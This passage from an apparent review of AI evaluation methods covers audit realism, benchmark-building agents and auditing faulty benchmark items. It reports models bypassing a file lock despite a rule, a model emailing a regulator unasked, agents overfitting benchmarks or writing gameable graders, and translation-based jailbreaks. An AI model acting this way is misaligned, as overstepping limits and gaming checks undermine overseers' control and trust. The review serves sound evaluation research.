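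The models still behaved differently from one another in the realistic setting. When a file was locked, all three sometimes got around the lock. After the researchers added a written rule against this, two of them stopped completely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation for each scenario by having Petri's auditor write four drafts of each step in a conversation. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target model criticized each draft and the auditor revised it. The copy then compared the revised drafts and chose the one most like real use.

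The table shows how often the target model rated a finished audit as more realistic than a real conversation. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With drafting and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits are still easy to recognize, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Copies of the same model both chose the drafts and rated the final transcripts, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular criteria for realism. These rates can't be compared with Lim and Neo's because the judges and the real conversations were different.

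More realistic conversations drifted further from the intended test. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the aim of the test only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But realism also improved in the conversations that kept to the intended test.

The researchers tried using a similar amount of computation to let the auditor explore many more branches of a conversation. This uncovered more worrying behavior, but the audits were less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, even the most realistic branches won only 18% of comparisons, while drafting and revision won 28% on the same 50 scenarios.

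Unrealistic tests can also hide some failures and exaggerate others. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a scenario made the harm obvious, but went along more often when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits. In the ordinary ones, it often took drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in response to extreme situations that the realistic audits did not create.

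### Harms that nobody has listed

Several studies have found that automated systems discover more weaknesses in models than people do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that this holds only for a given list of harms. Developers decide in advance which harms, languages and situations a benchmark covers. Automation can search that list more thoroughly than people can, but this does not reveal what the list is missing. People usually have to know a place or community to recognize the harms that occur there.

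Gaikwad compares this with the history of other fields. In the early 1990s, cryptographers mostly studied the mathematics of security systems, but almost all the fraud against cash machines came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices later proved to miss dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the tests worked for what they covered but did not reveal problems outside it.

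Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English. When a program translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave 35 unsafe responses out of 375 (9.3%). Another model labelled the responses, and nobody who spoke the languages checked them.

The experiment shows that English tests can miss failures, but it supports only part of the argument. The harms were the same in every language, so the experiment did not find a missing harm. It also needed no local experts. A person had to think of testing other languages, but an entirely automated process then exposed the gap in about two hours on a laptop.

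A good reply to Gaikwad is that developers can add harms to the list as they come to light after a model's release, then use automation to search for similar cases. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023, researchers using translated requests got unsafe responses from GPT-4 in 79% of cases, far more than in the new experiment, though the models and methods differ. But Gaikwad answers that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Faster updates won't help with a harm if nobody reports it in a form that reaches the developers.

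Exploratory tools can look partly beyond a predefined list of harms. Petri's auditor, for example, can take a conversation in directions that no researcher planned, and it sometimes finds unexpected behavior. But its judge scores the transcript on dimensions that someone chose, so the judge could miss a harm that fits none of them.

Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if, for example, an automated system working from an English-centered list found local harms in other countries as often as evaluators from those countries did. The experiment did not make this comparison, so how far automation can extend the list by itself is still unknown.

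### What experts supply

Experts must first define the behavior, and a small choice in the definition can change what a score means. In Bloom's test of self-preference, a model counted as biased whenever it chose its own work, whatever its reason. A model choosing at random among four equally good options would pick its own 25% of the time, so a rate of 25% might show no bias. This ambiguity matters less for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular model has a problem. Researchers using Bloom therefore normally read sample scenarios and revise the description before running a large test.

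Experts can also add harms that are missing from the list. Petrova and Burden drew their 37 behaviors from records of real incidents, experience attacking models, safety research and developers' own reports. For UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark that Gaikwad cites, the tests were based on queries written by 155 experts from African countries.

Finally, experts can judge whether a scenario is plausible in their own field. Petrova and Burden's raters knew about AI, but they might not notice that a simulated client had filled in the wrong tax form. Machine-learning researchers checked the errors in FLAWS, which were in machine-learning papers. Doctors or lawyers would need to check errors planted in medical papers or legal opinions.

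## Building a whole benchmark

Building a benchmark from items, reference answers, rubrics and judges requires deciding what it should measure and how the parts fit together. The table lists the main decisions in order, using an invented benchmark for tax advice as an example.

| Decision | What the builder settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability that the score should reflect | Noticing tax deadlines that a client hasn't asked about |
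| Grounding material | The sources for the tasks | Tax law and 200 client files without names |
| Task format | What the solver receives and hands back | A question and 30 files; a letter of advice |
| Environment | The tools, time and computing power available to the solver | A spreadsheet program and two hours, with no internet access |
| Grader | How an answer becomes a score | A judge using a rubric that a tax lawyer has checked |
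| Difficulty | Which solvers should fail, and how often | The best current model passes about half the tasks |
| Release | What to publish and when to replace it | Publish 20 tasks, keep 180 private and replace them every year |

Each decision limits the later ones. For instance, if the client files contain no overlooked deadlines, no rubric can test whether a model notices them. Builders also revisit earlier decisions, such as by looking for harder files when every model passes.

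*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, the evidence that a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains, a benchmark can give the same result every time and still leave out much of that ability. For example, a tax benchmark that covers only home sales might rank models reliably without showing how they handle inheritances.

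Projects divide decisions between people and agents in different ways. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in engineering software, experts chose the scenarios, set the acceptance criteria and reviewed every task. AI standardized the wording and helped write the programs that check the results.

*BenchMeUp* (2026), a system for building software benchmarks, leaves more to agents. A researcher describes the task, what each item should contain, which sources to use, what counts as a correct result and how many items are needed. Agents then find, build and test the items. For a benchmark on repairing Java programs, the researcher might ask for buggy programs, each with a test that exposes the bug. A repair would count as correct if that test passes and no other test starts to fail.

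### How AutoBenchmark works

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied how well an agent makes these decisions with different amounts of human direction. Their system, AutoBenchmark, comes from Meta and builds benchmarks that test AI agents on research work. It extends the Autodata loop from single questions to whole benchmarks. The agent, Muse Spark 1.1, repeats three stages:

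1. Proposal. The agent writes down the construct, compares at least three different designs and saves the sources it relies on. It turns one design into ten runnable tasks, each with an environment, instructions, a reference solution and grading criteria.
2. Solving. Muse Spark itself and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, attempt each task once, with up to 24 hours per task. A judge grades the results.
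3. Review. Five judges separately assess construct validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality.

Only a version that passes all five judges can become the basis for the next one. Among those that pass, the system picks the version with the lowest Muse Spark score. Each run lasts ten rounds.

The review is necessary because a low score can mean that the tasks are hard or broken. An agent that only tried to lower the solvers' scores could write impossible tasks. So before any solver starts, the system runs the agent's own reference solution in the real environment and grades it with the real grader. The solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1, and the agent gets up to ten tries per round to fix a failing version.

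This check shows that the environment works and that the grader accepts the intended answer. The answer could still be wrong, because the same agent wrote both the solution and the private answer that the grader compares it with. If the agent had misread the tax law, both would contain the same mistake.

The agent could also write tasks around the solvers' particular mistakes, because it sees their answers. From the second round on, another judge therefore compares each new version with the old one. It checks whether an author who had never seen the solvers' answers or scores would still have made each change.

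Two held-out solvers show whether the tasks are hard only for the Muse models. Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, attempts every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempts the final one.

### Four levels of human direction

Li and colleagues varied how much a person told the agent:

1. With no direction, the agent chose the subject, the construct and the design.
2. With a brief, a person stated in one sentence what to measure.
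3. With a detailed specification, a person also described how to measure it and chose the sources.
4. With continuing direction, a person also read the results between rounds and told the agent what to change.

They compared the first three levels on two subjects. The task in Rebuttal Bench is to judge whether a scientific paper's authors have resolved a reviewer's objections. Graveyard Bench is supposed to test whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table shows the held-out solvers' average scores out of 100, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

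| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed specification and chosen sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed specification and chosen sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that Opus 5 almost completely solved. A one-sentence brief changed Nemotron's score little. A detailed specification roughly halved Nemotron's score on Rebuttal Bench and lowered Muse Spark's from 84.4 to 43.5. The benchmark also became harder for both held-out solvers, so the agent had not just found weaknesses in the Muse models.

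The evidence from Graveyard Bench is weaker. Opus 5's score fell by 6.3 points between the brief and the detailed specification. With only ten tasks, each task is worth 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of ongoing human direction on a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, in which solvers repair bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. The agent building the benchmark had a detailed specification, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches. The agent continued alone in one, while in the other a person told it to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the program behaved.

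Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 with this advice and 88.1 without it, and Nemotron's was 48.8 with it and 83.8 without it. This comparison is cleaner than the others because both branches had the same subject, sources and starting point. But it was made only once, so we can't tell from it how often such advice would help.

### What the judges caught and what they may have missed

The judges found faults that could not be detected from the solvers' scores. In one version of a task about rebuttals, a supposedly neutral table included a note that two models were missing "as requested." From this, the solver could tell that the authors had not done what the reviewer wanted. The solvers got full marks, which could also have meant that the construct was too easy.

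Another version contained two well-known bugs. In one, the program doesn't clear its gradients, the numbers that tell it how to adjust the model, between training steps. In the other, it drops incomplete batches of data, which can leave a small dataset with no batches. The judge noted that programmers' forums explain both bugs, so the solvers had probably memorized the fixes.

The agent had also cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook that it never retrieved. The file it had saved as the chapter was identical to the home page of Harvard's school of public health.

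These checks affected which version the agent built on. In the fifth round of the detailed Rebuttal Bench run, Muse Spark scored 47.4, its lowest score up to then, but that version failed the feasibility review. The agent went back to the version from round three, and in round eight it produced one that all five judges approved and on which Muse Spark scored 43.5.

However, the sample tasks that Li and colleagues print suggest that the judges missed other problems, assuming the samples come from approved versions. In Graveyard Bench, the solver is supposed to receive a neutral research goal and propose its own ideas, without learning which idea has failed. In the printed task, the solver instead receives the failed idea, lockable pesticide storage for farming households, along with the trial that found no clear benefit, and must judge whether the evidence refutes the idea. A model could read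 this trial correctly and still propose dead-end ideas of its own.

The printed Rebuttal Bench task has a debatable answer key. A reviewer of a neuroscience paper asked for evidence about certain brain cells in mice. The authors supplied a different kind of evidence and admitted they could not make some of the recordings. The reviewer then wrote that the answers were satisfactory. The agent's key marks two of the three concerns as only partly resolved and the third as unresolved, and an answer that relies on the reviewer's satisfaction loses points.

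The reviewer may have been too lenient, as the agent assumed. But the answer key uses the agent's judgment over that of a specialist who had read the paper, and Li and colleagues report no check by another specialist. Some of the benchmark's difficulty may therefore come from having to guess the agent's opinion.

### Why the effect of direction is uncertain

The undirected result comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, so the scores of 98.0 and 65.9 come from different kinds of work. In another undirected run, the agent might have chosen a harder subject.

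The detailed specification came with hand-picked sources, including records of failed clinical trials and published peer reviews, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources. If most of the benefit came from the sources, a list of them might help nearly as much as a researcher's detailed plan. Giving the agent the same sources with only the one-sentence brief would test this.

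Muse Spark also wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and filled all five reviewing roles, so its mistakes could go unnoticed, as Kimi's could in Autodata. The held-out solvers are a partly independent check, but Muse Spark graded their answers too.

### Starting from an existing benchmark

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) got better results with less explicit direction. The system, from the biotechnology company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, needs only the name of a scientific field and an existing benchmark. It analyzes 100 questions from the benchmark and methods from published papers. These examples reflect many human decisions about what is worth measuring, so they give the system direction that AutoBenchmark's undirected agent lacked.

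The system first writes a concept, which names a subject, a type of data and the analysis required. It then writes a recipe for the data, question and answer, builds the task and has a solver attempt it three times. A task counts as hard if all three attempts fail and a judge finds that it has a clear, checkable answer. Otherwise the system revises the recipe and tries again, for up to ten rounds. After four unsuccessful revisions, it revises the concept instead.

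One biology task involved the short DNA tags that scientists attach to molecules before copying them. In the first version, the solver could find the number of original molecules just by counting the distinct tags. The revised data included copying errors, so some tags that looked distinct were faulty copies of others. The solver counted these as separate molecules in all three attempts. Real sequencing data contains such errors, so the revision made the task more realistic as well as harder.

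The researchers ran the system once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol, making 50 tasks per field each time. Ten models then attempted the tasks. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5. The overall rating is the average of verifiability (whether the question has one answer that can be checked), usefulness to science, and fitness for testing agents.

| Field | Who made the tasks | Average accuracy of ten models | Overall rating | Verifiability rating |
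|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | People | 79.8% | 3.18 | 2.43 |
| Computational biology | Opus 4.8 | 57.4% | 3.93 | 3.08 |
| Computational biology | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1% | 4.28 | 4.08 |
| Materials science | People | 95.7% | 2.54 | 4.76 |
| Materials science | Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 3.87 | 3.49 |
| Materials science | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| Clinical imaging | People | – | 2.23 | 2.38 |
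| Clinical imaging | Opus 4.8 | 71.1% | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| Clinical imaging | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.5% | 4.02 | 3.60 |

The generated tasks were harder in both fields that allow a comparison, and they received higher overall ratings in all three fields. But the ratings came from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same models that had written the tasks, not from scientists.

Opus 4.8 rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks above its own, so this doesn't seem to be simple favoritism. The criteria are a bigger problem. A task scores high on fitness if it needs planning, tools and several steps, and that is the kind of task the system was designed to produce. The hand-made materials benchmark scored only 1.39 for fitness, yet it beat both sets of generated tasks on verifiability. The raters also saw only the question and data, so their ratings don't show whether the reference answers were right.

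Selecting tasks that every attempt fails can favor tasks with wrong reference answers, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the reference answers for GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks are probably right, because two newer models usually gave the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched them 94.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, matched them 88.9% of the time. On Opus 4.8's tasks, neither model matched more than 82% of the reference answers, so more of those could be wrong.

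The same results show how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks that Opus 4.8 had made, and Astra scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had made. Kim and colleagues suggest rerunning the system with newer models. Generating a question cost $22 to $58 with Opus 4.8 and about $110 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so replacing 50 questions would cost about $1,100 to $5,700.

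A short brief can also be enough when existing data supplies the answers. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a request, such as testing whether a model can follow one speaker among several, and divides it into smaller tasks. The system then finds datasets that people have already labelled and turns them into new questions. For example, it used a labelled photograph of a German Shepherd to write a question about how a farmer should reassign the dog's herding duties.

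These researchers had people check the results, which Kim and colleagues did not. Reviewers checked every reference answer in 16 benchmarks of 200 items each and found 98.2% correct. The reviewers had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that built the items, so they may have missed mistakes that it could not recognize. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven benchmarks with images and text. Those benchmarks distinguish smaller models well but leave little room to measure the best ones.

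### Checking a benchmark without labels

Companies often want to test coding agents on their own software, where nobody has written a benchmark or labelled any answers. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built a system for this at Meta. An agent searches for changes engineers have made to the company's code. Each task gives a solver the title and summary of a change, and the code as it was before. GPT-5.5 scores the solver's version from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the engineers'. The solver passes if the score reaches a threshold, usually 75.

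The system decides whether to accept a benchmark by running models whose relative strength is already known. It applies two main checks, which the researchers call anchors:

- A clearly stronger model must pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than a weaker one. In most of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to beat Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which in turn had to beat Opus 4.5.
- Every model's pass rate must lie between 10% and 85%, so that the benchmark is neither too hard nor too easy.

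When a benchmark fails, the agent looks for the cause and makes repairs. For one group of developers, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent changed its search to find larger code changes, which led to 81 of the 96 tasks being replaced. Opus's pass rate then fell to 67% and Sonnet's to 59%.

The agent must make repairs in a set order, because it could otherwise reach the expected ranking by adjusting the scoring. It must first look for better tasks, then change how it presents them, then fix technical faults. It may change the pass threshold only as a last resort. The grader and the expected ranking stay fixed unless outside evidence shows that they are wrong. People review every decision to accept or reject a benchmark.

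The researchers then tested accepted benchmarks on comparisons the agent had not used. Across five groups of developers, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of new tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% when set to reason at length and 54.4% when set to reason briefly. Both differences were statistically significant and in the expected direction.

They also checked that the anchors would reject bad benchmarks. In one test, five deliberately broken graders scored the same 52 or so tasks. The last column shows how many of five pairs of models each grader ranked correctly by average score.

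| Grader | Pass rates | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 64–73% | 5 of 5 |
| Compares the code with the solution to a different task | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Reads only the solver's description of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 |
| Never sees the engineers' version | 90–100% | 5 of 5 |
| Scores only the length of the code | 54–65% | 3 of 5 |
| Passes anything that scores at least 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |

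The real grader failed the anchors, as did all five broken ones. It ranked the models in the right order, but two of the gaps between them were smaller than 5 points. Because small gaps are common with so few tasks, the researchers had set a looser rule before rescoring, and only the real grader passed it. A good benchmark can fail the anchors too, which is partly why people review the decisions.

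Another test measured how often luck alone produces the expected ranking. The researchers treated four reasoning settings of Opus 4.7 as four models and randomly swapped their results within each task, so that none was better than another. In simulations, such a benchmark passed the anchors within five attempts at most 1.4% of the time. However, the simulations drew new tasks at random, whereas a real agent chooses its repairs after seeing the results, which gives it more chances to produce the expected ranking.

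### Why passing is not enough

A benchmark of coding ability should rank a strong coding model above a weak one, and it is a warning sign if it doesn't. But many other tests would produce the same ranking. A physics exam would probably put these models in the same order without measuring whether they can work on Meta's code.

For example, one broken grader read only the solvers' descriptions of their work and never looked at any code, yet it ranked all five pairs correctly. It failed only because its pass rates were too high, and with a pass threshold of 94 it would have passed the looser rule. The loop's actual thresholds were between 60 and 80, and the limits on changing them make it less likely that a broken grader would pass this way.

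The anchors also miss faults that affect every model equally. A missing instruction lowers every model's score, so the ranking can still look right. Three engineers reviewed 30 of the tasks and rated 15 as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor, mostly because the instructions were unclear or incomplete. They also reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and found 5 wrong and 13 arguable. In all 5 wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solver for leaving out details that the task never mentioned.

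The agent can also misread a failure. In an early run, Opus 4.5 scored zero because the run used an invalid model name. The agent took the zero as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. The system accepted the resulting benchmark, and the researchers later withdrew it. The agent now has to check that the models ran properly before it interprets a score.

Meta can't release these benchmarks because they contain internal code. The answers are therefore less likely to be in the tested models' training data, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

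### Cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks

Running a long benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a short one that ranked models in the same order would be valuable. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to create substitutes for the established benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, in which solvers fix problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

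Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 short tasks and a program to grade them. It could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark and test its tasks on those models. The researchers kept three other models hidden. They then collected new answers from all ten models and counted how often the agent's benchmark ranked two models in the same order as the original.

The ten substitutes agreed with the originals on 41% to 69% of the pairs, and five did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best was Claude Opus 4.7's substitute for Terminal-Bench, which ranked 31 of 45 pairs correctly but is still far too unreliable to replace the original.

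Some agents fitted their benchmarks too closely to the results they could see. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, picked nine tasks on which the visible models' scores matched the expected ranking. Since nine was too few, it added 31 tasks on which all of these models had scored the same. The benchmark ranked 90% of the visible model pairs as expected, both during construction and after the agent expanded it to 50 tasks. When the researchers collected new answers from the same models, agreement fell to 55%. For pairs that included a hidden model, it was 32%.

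Others wrote graders that rewarded the wrong things. GPT-5.4's grader for software tasks checked answers for certain keywords, signs of code and a suitable length. When the researchers submitted a function that did nothing, surrounded by the right keywords and some padding, the grader still gave it high scores.

Opus 4.7 worked more carefully on its substitute for SWE-bench. It replaced tasks that every model solved, corrected wrong reference answers and undid changes that made the ranking worse. Agreement on visible pairs rose from 35% to 80% during construction, but final agreement across all pairs was 60%.

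These agents had a harder job than Shahidi and colleagues' agent in Benchmark Factory. They had to replace long tasks with short questions and rank models that were often similar in strength. The Benchmark Factory agent used real code changes and only had to separate models of clearly different strength. The five agents here could also rewrite the grader whenever the ranking looked wrong, which Benchmark Factory normally forbids. Both differences probably contributed to the poor results, but the experiment did not test them separately. None of the five agents used the newest models, such as Opus 5 or Astra, which might do better.

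## Finding faulty items and using expert review

Finished benchmarks still contain faults that their makers' checks missed, such as the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Agents can audit a finished benchmark by comparing the parts of an item with one another, running answers through the item's grader, or looking for suspicious patterns in many models' results. Experts then decide which flagged items need repair.

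### Comparing the parts of an item

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an auditing system called BenchGuard. For each task, it gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the computer setup. The model works out what the instruction asks for, then checks whether the solution does that and whether the script tests for it. It also looks for missing information, files and software. It reports each suspected fault with the relevant lines of code.

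The researchers had five models audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The audit still found 12 faults that the creators later confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified one file to analyze, but the reference solution read a different one. Another task required a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the grading script checked for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet," so a correct list would fail.

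The audit itself found these 12 faults, so they can't be used to estimate how many others it missed. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks that BenchGuard audited, fixing 24 separate problems. The five models together found 20 of these problems, but the best single model found only 13. All five also found that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged.

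Auditing the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes, but it produced many false alarms. Of the 383 findings, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions, and Tu and colleagues sorted these by type.

| Unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about the grading with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the setup already supplies | 44 |
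| Valid clarification that would not affect scores | 44 |
| Apparent contradiction that could change the answer | 24 |

The 24 apparent contradictions came from only five tasks, because several models reported the same ones. Sorting all 272 findings took less than an hour. Counting only the problems that at least three models found would leave less to sort but recover just 11 of the experts' 24.

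### Running answers through the grader

A grader's code can look correct and still produce wrong verdicts. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that confirmed such faults by running graders on test answers. One agent read the grader's code and wrote answers it might misgrade. A second agent, given only the code and the suspected fault, tried to refute the finding. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the graders for 27 of the 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

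For the software benchmark DeepSWE, the audit removed one section from each reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the removed sections may have been unnecessary, but this is an easy way to find weak tests. In MCP-Atlas, where a model grades the answers, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when the model graded identical input again.

An auditor can also start from solutions that have already passed. In *TestJack* (2026), an agent examines these solutions and writes new tests to expose any faults. A reviewing agent then compares the new tests with the task's instructions and decides which to keep.

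A task can also break after it passes an audit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, warns that tasks relying on live online services can become easier or harder over time. Maintainers therefore have to repeat some checks.

### Items that stronger models fail

Stronger models should be more likely than weaker ones to answer an item correctly. If they are less likely to, the answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a test on this idea, using a statistical method from the study of exams. For each item, they fitted this curve to the results of 114 models:

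P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key. The item's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply P changes with ability. P goes from c for the weakest models to d for the strongest.

Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1, so that the strongest models always agree with the key, and once with d = 0, so that they never do. They flagged the item if the curve with d = 0 fitted better. One flagged item is about business etiquette in Japan, and the preferred answer in its key claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

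The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then judged flagged and unflagged items after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. It found a wrong label or no single best answer in 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged 95% of the labels wrong, excluding items with no single best answer. These percentages measure agreement with a strong model, not with experts.

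When Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand, they found three main sources of bad labels:

- Mechanical rules had marked an answer as better because it met a formal requirement, such as a word limit, even when the other answer served the user better.
- New benchmarks had copied errors from older datasets without rechecking them.
- Some items had no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

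The method can't distinguish a question with a wrong answer key from one with a correct key and a very convincing wrong answer. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, although the researchers assumed the keys were right. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. The method also needs results from many models. With seven models instead of 114, the share of wrong labels in the top 100 items fell from 98% to 71%.

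### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a set of tests that a model's software fix must pass. Three engineers approved each task before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team verified any fault they reported.

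They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered two others as well. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

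The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Choosing tasks that a model fails works well for finding tests that reject right answers but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because models usually pass those tasks.

Success on a faulty task can also suggest that a model saw related material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for. Similarly, Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score answers, matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had trained on related data.

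OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which its author did with Claude's help. The most common fault was weak tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

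### Spending a limited expert budget

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. An agent flags 150 items, and 80 of those really are faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If experts review the 150 flagged items and repair the 80 faulty ones, 20 faults remain, and the faulty share of the dataset falls from 10% to 2%. If they reviewed 150 random items instead, they would find only about 15 faults.

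However, the experts would not know that 20 faults remained. Their review covers only the first row of the table, which would look the same if the other 850 items contained 200 faults. The experts therefore need to check a random sample of the unflagged items as well.

If reviewers check 60 of the 850 unflagged items and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the unflagged items are faulty. If 5% were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound items in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Since 5% of 850 is about 42, the result rules out 200 remaining faults but not 40. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of items checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items without a fault.

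In this example, a sample of 60 would contain at least one fault about three-quarters of the time. A single fault would raise the upper limit to about 8%, but the experts would also learn about a kind of mistake the agent overlooks. They could then have the agent search the remaining items for similar mistakes.

Unflagged items can hold many faults. In Land and Bikel's data, roughly 550 unflagged items (3%) have a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with about 710 flagged items. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of that benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, at least 194 more than OpenAI's filter had flagged. However, the new edition also fixed problems that OpenAI may not have counted, such as instructions that gave away the solution.

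Experts can also save time if the audit shows them where to look within an item. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a system from the company Cleanlab that gives every field in a record a trustworthiness score. In their example, a model had copied the date on an invoice as February 31. The system gave the date a score of 0.03 out of 1 and the seller's name 0.99, so a reviewer would know to check the date.

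### Two tests of guided review

FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items by hand. The formulas were wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. Some omitted part of the sentence's meaning. Correcting the formulas raised three models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

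The researchers then tested whether a model could have guided this work. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, marked each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and proposed replacements for those it marked wrong or uncertain. A simulated reviewer that never made mistakes checked the uncertain items first, then the ones marked wrong. On FOLIO, 90% of the formulas were correct after the reviewer had checked about 20% of the items. If the reviewer had instead checked the original formulas in random order, reaching 90% would have required checking 76% of them.

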